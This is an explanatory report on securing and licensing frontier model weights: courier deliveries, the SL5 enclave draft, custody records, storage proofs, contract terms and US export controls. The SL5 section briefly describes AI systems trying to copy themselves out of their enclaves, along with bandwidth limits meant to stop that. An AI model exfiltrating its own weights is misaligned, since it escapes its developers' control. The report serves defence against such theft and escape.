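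An eavesdropper can record encrypted files crossing a network without anyone noticing and keep them in case the key leaks. If the weights are shipped on a drive, people will notice if it goes missing, but a thief who has an hour alone with it can copy it and put it back. Encryption protects the weights in both cases as long as the key stays secret.

Drives can also carry malicious software onto an otherwise isolated network. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, is thought to have reached their isolated control systems on USB drives. A licensee should therefore open a delivered drive on a separate machine first.

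### The delivery to Los Alamos

OpenAI reportedly used couriers in 2025 to deliver its o3 model to Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. The official accounts cover the agreement and the result, but not how the model was transported.

OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory announced their agreement on 30 January 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) said the company would work with Microsoft to deploy o1 or another model from the same series on the Venado supercomputer. Researchers from the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories would share Venado. OpenAI also promised a selective review of the model's uses and advice on safety from its researchers with security clearances. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced the same day that Venado would move to a classified network.

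On 28 August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that Venado, which had moved to the classified network "earlier this year", was running o3. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2025), the government agency responsible for the three laboratories, published almost the same text but referred only to OpenAI's "latest o-series reasoning models". None of these announcements mentions how the weights got to New Mexico.

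Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* reports that OpenAI's representatives arrived in May 2025 with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3. The journalist Joshua Keating, who published the article in April 2026, did not see the delivery. He visited the laboratory about eight months later, in January 2026, and names no source for the guards and briefcases. The detail is plausible, and the officials he interviewed may well have known about it, but his account is the only evidence for it.

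The accounts also differ slightly on the order of events. The laboratory's August announcement could be read to mean that Venado moved to the classified network before it started running o3. Vox reports that the model arrived in May, that scientists used it for a wide range of research, and that Venado moved in August. Both accounts can be true if the laboratory was announcing only the start of classified work. On Vox's timeline, Venado was not yet on the classified network when the briefcases arrived. But Vox also describes the laboratory's computers as a closed system with no connection to the wider internet, which would be reason enough to bring the weights by hand.

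Nobody has said publicly whether OpenAI encrypted the drives, who held the keys, or what happened to the drives afterwards. Armed guards deter robbers only during the journey, but the weights may then stay on the supercomputer for years, and its administrators might be able to read them. OpenAI's promised review of how people use the model would not restrict who can copy the weights.

Isolation also had drawbacks. Vox reports that moving Venado cut off several research projects that had been using it. A model on an isolated machine becomes outdated unless the developer makes another trip to deliver a new one.

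### The SL5 Standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules that would make couriers a routine way to move weights. SL5 means Security Level 5, the highest level in RAND's 2024 report. A developer at this level should be able to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

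The standard comes from a non-profit task force that wants developers to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029. It is a preliminary draft, version 0.1, and is not binding. The draft lists the security chiefs of OpenAI and other companies among its contributors, but says that being listed does not imply endorsement.

Under the draft, a developer does its most sensitive work on an air-gapped network. The machines on that network that can read the weights are in weight enclaves, which are smaller isolated networks, each inside a single building. The developer trains, fine-tunes and runs the model in these enclaves. An enclave runs only code that the developer has tested and signed, and nobody may write and run programs interactively inside it. Researchers elsewhere on the air-gapped network send requests to the model and receive its answers.

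Hardware at the enclave's boundary limits how much data can leave each second. This works because a model is so much larger than its answers. At 1 MB per second, the example model needs a million seconds to leave, or about 11.6 days. The same limit lets out 250,000 tokens a second, at 4 bytes per token, which could serve 5,000 people at 50 tokens a second each. Lower limits make theft slower but leave less room for answers:

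| Outbound limit | Time for 1 TB to leave | Tokens that can leave each second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 312 million |
| 1 MB per second | 11.6 days | 250,000 |
| 100 KB per second | 116 days | 25,000 |
| 10 KB per second | 3.2 years | 2,500 |

These times assume that the thief gets the whole connection. If genuine answers take up nine tenths of a 1 MB limit, the theft takes 116 days. But a thief can halve the time by first compressing the weights to 4 bits each.

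Thiergart and colleagues say each organisation should set its own limit according to the size of its model and the attackers it expects. They want the limit to make theft infeasible even if nobody detects the attempt. By that test, 1 MB per second looks far too high, because an attacker prepared to work for years can easily wait 12 days. It mainly helps a developer that is confident it would notice the theft within about a week. At 10 KB per second, the model would probably be obsolete before the attacker finished copying it.

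A developer that chooses such a low limit has to send less data out of the enclave. The draft suggests removing a model's reasoning from its answers before they leave, combining results inside the enclave, and moving systems that need a lot of data into it. It acknowledges that the method fails if the necessary outputs are not much smaller than the model.

The limit on outgoing data has to be in hardware so that an attacker who controls every computer inside the enclave still cannot raise it. That attacker might be the model itself, since the draft also considers AI systems that try to copy themselves out. But the limit does not stop someone from training a rival model on the answers, because even at 1 MB per second, more than 21 billion tokens can leave in a day.

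The limiter slows legitimate transfers as much as theft, so a developer would need the same 11.6 days to send the example model to a licensee. The draft therefore requires encrypted physical media for any transfer that exceeds the limit, even between two enclaves of the same developer, which may not have a direct network connection.

Developers may find this the hardest rule in the draft to accept. Training a model across several sites normally means exchanging updates constantly. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that the sites could exchange them once a day on drives, but concede that such training may be infeasible. They also list as an open question whether long-distance connections can be secured against states at all. For the less sensitive parts of the network, they allow connections between buildings if the traffic passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers,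 so that a flaw in one device does not expose the traffic.

A site that follows the draft must also send incoming data first to a staging area physically separate from its internal systems. Software screens the data there, and people review what the software flags. A licensee could use such an area to run its own checks on a delivered model.

### Handling the drive and the key

The draft calls for "appropriate physical safeguards" when weights travel on drives but doesn't describe them in detail. Most of the safeguards the parties need are ordinary practice for moving evidence or valuables.

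For the example model, two employees of the developer would encrypt the weights inside the enclave and copy them to a drive. They would also prepare a spare drive, encrypted with a different key. They would seal the first drive in a tamper-evident bag and start a chain-of-custody record with the drive's serial number, the seal number, the hash of the manifest for the encrypted files, and their own names. Whenever the drive changed hands, both sides would add the time, the place, the condition of the seal and their signatures. On arrival, the licensee would check the serial and seal numbers against the record, hash the encrypted files on an isolated machine and sign for them.

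If the seal is broken or the custody record has a two-hour gap, the parties know whom to ask. But the record cannot prove that nobody copied the drive, because a skilled thief may be able to replace a seal. Copying also leaves every bit unchanged, so a matching hash rules out only damage and alteration. Encryption makes a copy harmless only if the thief lacks the key, so the key should not be carried with the drive.

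The developer should send the key by a separate route, and only after the licensee has signed for the drive. If the site has a connection, a key broker can send the key straight to verified hardware. Otherwise, a second courier can bring it on another day, in a device that requires a code to release it. If the drive goes missing on the way, the developer destroys that drive's key so that no one can decrypt the weights on it, then sends the spare drive.

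Suppose a thief has a 1 percent chance of getting the drive and a 1 percent chance of getting the key. If the two are independent, the chance of getting both is 0.01 percent. But if one employee arranges transport for both, bribing that employee may be enough to get them, and the chance could be close to 1 percent again.

Two-person control addresses this. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires two authorised people to approve critical operations on the weights or their keys, and at least one must hold the highest of its five internal clearances. The developer can enforce the rule by splitting a key between them. The draft also requires two people with that clearance to be present in the rooms where such machines stand, and anyone without it needs an escort. For a delivery, the equivalent would be two couriers who travel together and have no access to the key.

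Two people can still conspire, so the US government catalogue of security controls that the draft builds on suggests rotating these duties so that a would-be thief cannot count on having the same partner. Companies are also less able than governments to investigate their staff. Thiergart and colleagues doubt whether private vetting can be good enough against states and suggest that developers may need government help.

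### Cloud platforms as custodians

Developers also give their weights to cloud companies, which run the models for their own customers. The cloud company is then both the custodian of the weights and the operator of the machines that run them. Amazon's documentation for Bedrock, its service for running models from several developers, describes this arrangement in unusual detail.

In each region where Bedrock operates, Amazon keeps one "model deployment account" for each developer. The Bedrock team owns and runs these accounts. After a developer delivers a model, Amazon copies the software for running it into them. The developer has no access to the accounts, so it cannot see customers' requests or the model's answers. Ownership of the accounts largely determines what each party can do with the copies inside them:

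| Party | Read the weights | Run the model | Delete the copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes, unless technical controls prevent its staff from doing so | Yes | Yes |
| Developer | No, but it still has the original | Only as a customer | No, it has to rely on Amazon |
| Customer | No | Yes, through the API | No |

The arrangement protects customers from the developer better than it protects the developer from Amazon. A hospital can use the model without showing patient records to the company that trained it, but the developer has to trust Amazon's security, staff and contract. A large cloud company has strong reasons not to betray a supplier, but it is an obvious target for anyone who wants the weights of several developers.

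Serving many regions also means keeping many copies. If a developer offers its model in ten regions, Amazon would have to remove it from ten accounts, as well as any backups, when the agreement ends. The developer cannot inspect those accounts, so it would have to accept Amazon's word or an auditor's report that the model was removed.

A developer could keep more control by delivering only encrypted weights and releasing the key to attested machines, though Amazon could still delete the model or switch it off. The customer would be no better off, because it would have no copy and would lose the model if either company withdrew it. Customers that cannot accept this need an escrow agreement or a copy of the weights delivered to them.

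### Keeping retired models

A developer can also keep weights in custody without planning to transfer them to anyone. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It noted that retiring a model has downsides for users who value it and researchers who want to study it, and raised the possibility that models have interests of their own. The company did not promise to keep every old model available to the public.

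Storing a terabyte of weights at ordinary cloud prices costs a few hundred dollars a year, a tiny fraction of the cost of training. Keeping the model runnable for decades is harder. The developer has to keep the tokenizer, chat template and inference code along with the weights, and either preserve suitable processors or adapt the code to new ones. A set of recorded prompts and answers would let future engineers check that the model still behaves as it did originally.

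Extra copies protect against loss but, like escrow deposits, give thieves more targets. Encrypting the copies makes a theft far less serious, but losing the key would mean losing every copy, so the developer would do well to split the key among custodians.

Anthropic's promise to keep old models lasts only as long as the company, so it gives no protection in a bankruptcy, when a buyer might see no reason to keep them. Outsiders also can't check whether the promise is being kept, so a developer could delete a retired model without them noticing.

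A proposal published in 2026 would have developers register a fingerprint of each model when they archive it and regularly publish a short proof that they still hold the matching file. The argument for it is that a long public record of such proofs would gradually earn trust, as a register of deeds does. The scheme also carries less risk of theft than escrow, because nobody makes another copy, but if the developer disappears, nobody else has the weights.

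### Proof of retrievability

A custodian that returns the file's hash hasn't proved it still has the file, because it could have deleted the terabyte and kept the 32-byte hash. The verifier can instead send a fresh random number *r* and ask for H(*r*, file), which the custodian can compute only if it has the file. But the verifier has to know the right answer to check the response.

Before depositing its model with a custodian, a developer can pick 120 secret random numbers and compute the correct answer for each. The answers take up less than 4 KB and let the developer ask the custodian for one a month for ten years. Each check makes the custodian read the whole file and detects even a single wrong bit. But the list eventually runs out, and outsiders can't take part in the checks.

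In 2007 the cryptographers Ari Juels and Burton Kaliski introduced proofs of retrievability, which check random samples of a stored file. Before the deposit, the owner adds redundant data with an error-correcting code, so anyone can rebuild the file if a small part is lost. The owner then divides the result into blocks and gives each one a tag, a number that only someone with a secret key can compute. The verifier later asks about a random selection of blocks.

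Hovav Shacham and Brent Waters showed in 2008 how the custodian can answer for all the selected blocks at once. In simplified form, the tag for block *m*(*i*) is

*t*(*i*) = F(*i*) + *a* · *m*(*i*) (mod *p*),

where *a* is secret and F(*i*) is a random-looking number derived from the secret key and the block's position. The verifier sends the positions it has chosen, with a random multiplier *v*(*i*) for each. The custodian returns two sums,

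*M* = Σ *v*(*i*) · *m*(*i*) and *T* = Σ *v*(*i*) · *t*(*i*),

and the verifier checks whether *T* = Σ *v*(*i*) · F(*i*) + *a* · *M*.

Suppose *p* = 101, *a* = 7, and the verifier asks about two blocks with values 20 and 50. If F is 11 for the first and 90 for the second, their tags are 11 + 140 = 151 and 90 + 350 = 440, which leave remainders of 50 and 36 when divided by 101. With multipliers of 2 and 3, the custodian returns *M* = 40 + 150 = 190, which leaves 89, and *T* = 100 + 108 = 208, which leaves 6. The verifier computes 2 × 11 + 3 × 90 + 7 × 89 = 915, which also leaves 6. If the custodian had lost the second block and guessed 51, *M* would be 92, the verifier would get 27 instead of 6, and the check would fail.

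A real system uses a much larger prime and tags blocks of several kilobytes. With 4 KB blocks, the tags for the example model add less than 1 percent to its size, and an answer is about 4 KB however many blocks it covers.

If 1 percent of the blocks are missing, a randomly chosen block is intact 99 percent of the time. The chance that 460 random blocks are all intact is

0.99⁴⁶⁰ ≈ 0.0098,

so checking 460 blocks finds the loss with about 99 percent probability. The number is the same for a gigabyte and for a terabyte. For the example model, the custodian has to read less than 2 MB.

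The check will probably miss smaller losses, just as a licensee's sampling of a delivered file would, so the owner adds redundant data first. If the redundant data can repair a loss of up to 1 percent, any loss too large to repair is also large enough for the check to find. The owner must also hide which blocks help to repair each other, or a malicious custodian could delete just those blocks and cause a small loss that can't be repaired.

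This works well for checking on an escrow agent. A developer that wants to prove to the public that it still has its own model needs a different version, because whoever knows the secret key can produce correct answers without the file. The developer could publish the root of a Merkle tree and answer each challenge with the requested blocks and the hashes needed to check them against the root. For 460 blocks of 4 KB, each answer would be about 2.3 MB, most of it readable weights. To keep the weights secret, the developer would have to publish a zero-knowledge proof that it knows the blocks, or show them only to an auditor. The choice of blocks must also come from a source the developer cannot predict, or it could prepare the answers in advance and delete the rest of the file.

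These checks don't show that the file is a model. A developer could register a terabyte of zeros and pass every check without storing them, since a program can generate zeros on demand. Someone independent therefore has to run the model at registration and confirm that the published value matches the files used to run it. A licensee with readable copies of the same files could also compute the value and compare it with the published one. If the developer registers an encrypted copy, the auditor should periodically check that the key still exists, because the proofs would keep passing after the key was lost.

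A proof also applies only to the time of the challenge. A developer that passes in June can delete the model in July, and the public would learn of it only at the next check, when it would be too late to recover the file.

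## Contract terms, property rights and export controls

Once a licensee can read the weights, the developer must rely on the law to control what happens to them. Trade secret law usually gives the developer its strongest claim, copyright may give it none, and a contract binds only the parties who agreed to it.

### Trade secrets

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects information that is valuable because competitors do not know it and cannot readily discover it, if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The EU adopted nearly the same test in its Trade Secrets Directive that year. The weights of a closed frontier model are clearly valuable, so a dispute is likely to depend on how the developer protected them, including how it transferred them to licensees.

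A single careless transfer can end trade secret protection for model weights. The US Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that an owner who discloses a trade secret to someone with no duty of confidence loses its property right in the secret. The licensee should therefore sign a confidentiality agreement before it receives anything readable, including a test copy. The duty of confidence should last as long as the weights remain secret, even if the licence ends sooner. In *Structured Capital Solutions v. Commerzbank* (2016), a federal court in New York rejected a trade secret claim over information the owner had shared under a confidentiality agreement that later expired.

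Trade secret law requires only reasonable security. In 1970 a federal appeals court held that DuPont did not have to put a roof over a half-built chemical plant to hide it from aerial photographers. What is reasonable depends on the circumstances, and a judge would probably expect more than a password for a file that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce. Even if encrypted drives, access logs and a chain-of-custody record fail to stop a theft, they help the developer show in court that it took reasonable precautions.

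Trade secret law also applies to people who never signed a contract. The developer can sue a company that acquired the weights if the company knew, or should have known, that someone had stolen them. It cannot sue a rival that trained a similar model independently or lawfully reverse engineered a product. Whether training a model on another model's answers counts as lawful reverse engineering is unclear, so the licence should expressly forbid such training. If the weights spread online, whoever leaked them still owes damages, but the developer probably cannot stop strangers from using them.

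### Copyright

No US appeals court appears to have decided whether copyright protects weights. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the Supreme Court refused to protect an ordinary telephone directory because copyright requires creativity, not just effort. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the appeals court in Washington held that a copyrighted work needs a human author. Training software sets the example model's trillion weights automatically, without an engineer choosing any of them.

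A developer would argue that copyright protects its weights because its engineers chose the data, the architecture and the training settings. It could also point to the US Copyright Act's broad definition of a computer program, which includes instructions a computer uses indirectly to bring about a result. The case against protection looks stronger, because choosing the inputs to a process is different from writing its output. British law may be more favourable to developers because it grants copyright in some works without a human author to whoever arranged for their creation. However, the government has considered abolishing that rule, and nobody seems to have tested it on weights.

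Weights may also contain other people's works. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA, a German music rights society, against OpenAI, holding that a model that had memorised song lyrics contained copies of them. A week earlier, the High Court in London had ruled in Getty Images v Stability AI that an image model's weights were not an infringing copy, because they did not store the pictures. Both rulings were open to appeal, but a licensee that keeps the weights on a server in Germany may face claims that it would not face in Britain.

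### What a contract adds

A contract can forbid things that no property right covers, such as moving the weights to another building. But contracts generally affect only their parties, as Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote in *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996). If an employee of the licensee gives the weights to a stranger, the licensee may be in breach, but the stranger is not, because they never accepted the licence.

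This gap is widest for published weights, which are no longer secret. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K2 requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name. If copyright does not protect the weights, Moonshot may have no claim against a company that got them from a third party without accepting the licence. A developer that sells weights privately can rely on trade secret law as well as its contract, as long as it keeps the weights secret.

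### Terms in the order of the transfer

Negotiated licences for frontier weights rarely become public. Published licences, such as Meta's for Llama 3.1 (2024), show how developers handle some of the same issues, although Meta wrote that one for recipients who mostly pay nothing.

The contract for the example model defines the deliverable by the hash of its manifest, but it needs a second, wider definition for the restrictions. If the licence restricted only files that match the hash, the licensee could convert the weights to 4 bits and claim that the new files were unrestricted. The wider definition should cover the delivered files and anything made from them, including compressed copies, fine-tuned versions and extracted parts.

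The contract then sets out the conditions precedent, which are events that must occur before a party has to perform. Before the developer releases the key, the licensee's site might have to pass its security audit, a bank might have to confirm that it holds the fee, and the developer might need an export licence. Neither side should be able to block a condition just by refusing to sign something. The parties also need a deadline. If the conditions are still unmet after, say, 90 days, the bank returns the fee and the developer destroys the key, so the licensee can't decrypt its copy of the weights.

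The acceptance period starts when the key arrives. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which most US states follow for sales of goods, a buyer accepts goods by not rejecting them after a reasonable chance to inspect them. Courts have disagreed about how far the Code covers software, so the parties should set the acceptance period and test themselves. They also have to decide what rejection means, since a licensee that rejects readable weights still has them. The contract could make the refund depend on deletion, although a certificate of deletion is hard to verify.

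Meta supplies Llama 3.1 "as is", without warranties. A licensee that pays a large fee should ask the developer to warrant that it has the right to license the model, that the stated scores are accurate, and that it knows of no hidden behaviour. The licensee should also ask for an indemnity, a promise to cover its losses if authors or publishers sue over the training data. The Munich ruling makes the indemnity valuable, especially if it covers every country where the licensee may keep the weights.

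The licence should list the permitted sites and the employees, contractors and administrators of rented servers who may access the weights there. The licensee may need to record each person's nationality or residence because of export rules. US law restricts discrimination by citizenship in hiring, so the licensee should collect this information separately from recruitment. The licence should also require the developer's consent to any sale of the licensee, because a competitor could otherwise get the weights by buying the licensee.

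To check compliance, the developer will want to inspect access logs, staff lists and machine configurations. The licensee may not want the developer's engineers near its confidential data, so an independent auditor can inspect them instead and report only breaches. Audits might take place once a year with ten working days' notice, and immediately if someone suspects a leak. An audit can find weak passwords and unapproved users, but it would probably miss a copy of the weights on a drive in someone's home.

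Remedies are difficult to design because a leak can cost the developer far more than it earned from the licence. Suppose a licensee pays $50 million for a model that cost $300 million to train, and the contract caps its liability at the fee. If a leak destroys the model's commercial value, the developer recovers at most a sixth of its training cost. Few licensees could accept unlimited liability, so the parties might agree on a higher cap for leaks, backed by insurance or a bank guarantee. They can also fix the damages in advance. US courts generally enforce such a sum if it is reasonable in light of the expected or actual loss. In England, under the Supreme Court's ruling in *Cavendish Square v. Makdessi* (2015), the sum is unenforceable if it is out of all proportion to the developer's legitimate interest in performance. A developer should record how it arrived at the figure.

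The parties have to divide the rights in fine-tuned versions of the model. Under Meta's licence, the licensee owns the modifications it makes, but Meta keeps its rights in the original. This works poorly for a closed model if the licensee produces a full new set of weights, because most of their value still comes from the developer. The rights are easier to divide if the licensee trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights used alongside the originals. The licensee can own the adapter and keep it when the licence ends, though it will be of little use without the model. Any file that merges the two should remain under the same restrictions as the original.

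### When a transfer counts as an export

Export controls can override the parties' agreement. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations. Sending controlled technology abroad is an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States also counts, as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. US citizens and permanent residents are not foreign persons. A California developer that gives readable weights to a French engineer on a work visa may therefore have exported them to France.

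BIS also has a rule for encrypted files that suits sending the encrypted weights first and the key later. Sending unclassified technology abroad is not an export if strong end-to-end encryption protects it throughout and nobody deliberately stores it in Russia or a country under a US arms embargo. But if the technology needs a licence, knowingly sending the key that would release it needs one too. The legally important step is therefore usually sending the 32-byte key rather than the encrypted weights.

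| Act | Can a foreign person read the weights? | Probable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Sending readable weights to a site abroad | Yes | An export |
| Giving readable weights to a foreign employee in the US | Yes | A deemed export |
| Sending an encrypted copy abroad without the key | No | Not an export, if the conditions for encryption are met |
| Sending the key to the foreign licensee's staff | Yes | Needs the same permission as the weights |
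| Sending the key to protected hardware abroad | Not if the hardware works | Unsettled |
| Answering a foreign user's prompts through an API | No | Disputed |

BIS keeps a numbered list of controlled items, and companies can export most unlisted technology to most countries without a licence. They still need a licence for exports to embargoed countries and some blacklisted companies, and for certain military uses.

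### The control on weights, 2025 to 2026

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added some model weights to its export control list through the AI Diffusion Rule. Developers needed a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models to any country. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), the rule covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, and BIS would review licence applications with a presumption of denial. The law firm King & Spalding noted that the controls excluded open-weight models and smaller closed models, and that licence exception AIA was available for some transfers. The rule also covered weights that developers produced abroad on advanced chips made with US technology.

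A licensee could not tell from the size of a weight file whether the model's training passed the threshold, so the developer would have to disclose or certify its training computation. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token of training text. If the example model used all of its trillion parameters for every token, it would reach 10²⁶ operations after about 17 trillion tokens. If it used only a thirtieth of them for each token, as some large models do, it would need 500 trillion tokens, though its weight file would be the same size.

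The control never took effect in practice. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with parts of the rule, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule. Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reported that officials at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had been told not to enforce it and that a formal notice would follow. The notice came 18 months later, when BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) confirmed that the agency had never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) dates the change to 19 November 2026 and lists the removal of the entry for model weights and the rule on foreign-made weights.

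The November rule mainly concerns remote access to chips. A data centre abroad may need a licence if it rents large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. A licensee with a Chinese parent company could therefore have trouble finding somewhere to run the example model, even if the weights needed no licence.

### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

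By then the Commerce Department had restricted models without using the list. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to keep two new models from foreign nationals. Mythos 5 was the company's most capable model, and Fable 5 was a version with extra safeguards that it had released to the public three days earlier. Lawfare described the order as the first US export control on an AI model rather than on the chips used to train one.

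Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried a Bloomberg report. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which BIS can use to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular item.

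Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company received the letter at 5:21 pm that day. An account published by Mondaq (2026) says it had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it disabled both models for everyone and left its other models running. It understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. The company replied that the demonstration it had seen found only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

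Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed it to supply Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The permission also covered those organisations' foreign employees (Tech Policy Press, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 the next day (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use, and work with the government on how it releases models. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

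The legal basis for Lutnick's order was weak. *Harvard Law Review* points out that the regulation he cited covers military intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, but his order applied to foreign nationals from every country. A user who sends a prompt also does not see the weights, architecture or source code. BIS had said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release of it, and it had long treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. The government could argue that users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, but the rules on deemed exports exclude compiled programs even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from one.

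WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that BIS already had authority over remote access. BIS had backed a bill to extend its powers to cover it, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued over the directive on 23 June, but the controls ended a week later, so the court may have little left to decide.

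These doubts mostly concern access to a hosted model. According to *Harvard Law Review*, access to the weights themselves is probably a release of technology. If a developer received a similar letter a day before delivering the example model to a foreign licensee, it would have a much weaker argument for going ahead.

### Suspension and force majeure

A force majeure clause excuses a party from performing when an event beyond its control prevents it. Queen Mary University of London research on the main AI vendors' standard terms, reported in the Solicitors Journal (2026), found that many vendors can suspend the service when the law requires it. The terms often treat government orders as force majeure but usually still require the customer to pay. A customer on a $10 million annual contract would have paid about $490,000 for the 18 days in June.

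The harm such an order does to a licensee depends on how the licensee holds the weights. A licensee that already had readable weights in London could have kept running the model, although a broadly worded order might have prevented it from passing the weights to another company. If the licensee ran an encrypted copy on a 72-hour lease, a cautious developer would probably have stopped renewing the lease, and the model would have been down for about 15 days. A 30-day lease could have lasted through the whole episode.

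The licence cannot require the developer to break the law, but it can divide the burden of a suspension between the parties. The *Solicitors Journal* suggests prompt notice, a duty to try to overcome the disruption, a lower fee if the customer has to use a weaker model, and a right to leave without penalty. It also suggests making the provider responsible for finding out whether its product needs an export licence and obtaining one, while the customer promises to obey the export licence's conditions. For weights, the parties should add that a suspension is not a breach by the licensee, and that the developer may not use it as a reason to demand their deletion.

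Good staff records could limit the damage. Unlike Anthropic, a licensee with 40 approved employees of known nationality might have continued with its US staff alone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised developers and customers to consider whether they need such controls. Staff records would help a foreign licensee much less, because the order also covered companies incorporated outside the United States. A second model that it could switch to would protect it better.

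### Government access before release

Ten days before the directive, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary process for developers to show advanced models to the government before releasing them. According to Mondaq, the reviews last up to 30 days and focus on cyber capabilities and other security concerns, and the order rules out any mandatory licence. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* says a classified threshold determines which models are covered. It contrasts this with the EU's AI Act, which publicly sets out the AI Office's powers to demand information and evaluate models.

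The administration finished the framework in August (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026) but did not publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) wrote in mid-October that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who could read it, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with other governments. He calls it a de facto licensing system. Developers also have reason to doubt that the framework is entirely voluntary, since the government imposed the June controls on Anthropic even though the company had given it an early look at the model.

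On 29 September six technology companies signed a separate White House accord. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes voluntary commitments to internal controls, risk reviews and outside audits. A licensee could ask the developer to include the relevant audit findings in its warranties. The government's own small testing centre had a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent director in November, and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

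The framework concerns public releases, so it may not apply to a private transfer to one licensee. A developer that plans to take part should still allow for the 30 days when it promises a delivery date. If the government asks for changes to the model during the review, the hash in the contract will no longer match the model, and the acceptance test may have to be repeated.

### Should a transfer of weights need a licence?

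Supporters of a licence requirement argue that the government has to act before a transfer of weights because the developer cannot later undo what the recipient does with them. Just Security notes that an adversary who has the weights can run the model without restrictions, adapt it for malicious purposes, or study it to build a rival. Critics of the June directive often accept this argument. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* agrees that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, but calls the directive arbitrary because it followed no formal test or agreed threshold. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in law.

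Opponents doubt that export controls can contain information. The US government restricted exports of strong encryption in the 1990s, but the policy failed once such software was freely available worldwide, according to the *Solicitors Journal*. The journal says frontier AI differs because developers keep the best models on their own servers and running them usually takes data-centre hardware. Both differences shrink as open models improve. The day after the June directive, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download. Another article in *Just Security* argues that controls on open models would not fully stop them from spreading and would harm innovation and American influence. It proposes deciding how to release each model according to its risks.

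The encryption dispute also produced the main First Amendment precedents. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the Constitution protects computer source code as speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another court allowed restrictions on code that unlocked DVDs because the restrictions targeted what the code did rather than what it expressed. Weights fit the second case better, since people can learn very little by reading a trillion numbers. A researcher who publishes weights for others to study has a stronger free speech claim than a company that secretly sells them to one customer.

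Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question open but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections. The Supreme Court set out such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which required a film censor to decide quickly, go to court promptly and prove that the film was unprotected. Similar rules for model weights would give a developer a deadline for the government's decision and prompt review by a judge, neither of which Anthropic had in June. They would also let the parties to a licence set a realistic delivery date.

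Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that timing matters most. Developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and US rules largely exempt published technology and software anyway. Export controls therefore have to act while someone can still stop the transfer, which in a private sale means just before the developer releases the key. A licence requirement could work at that point because the developer knows who the recipient is and can still refuse. It would achieve little if the same customer could download an equally capable model the next day.

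## Tracing leaked copies and proving deletion

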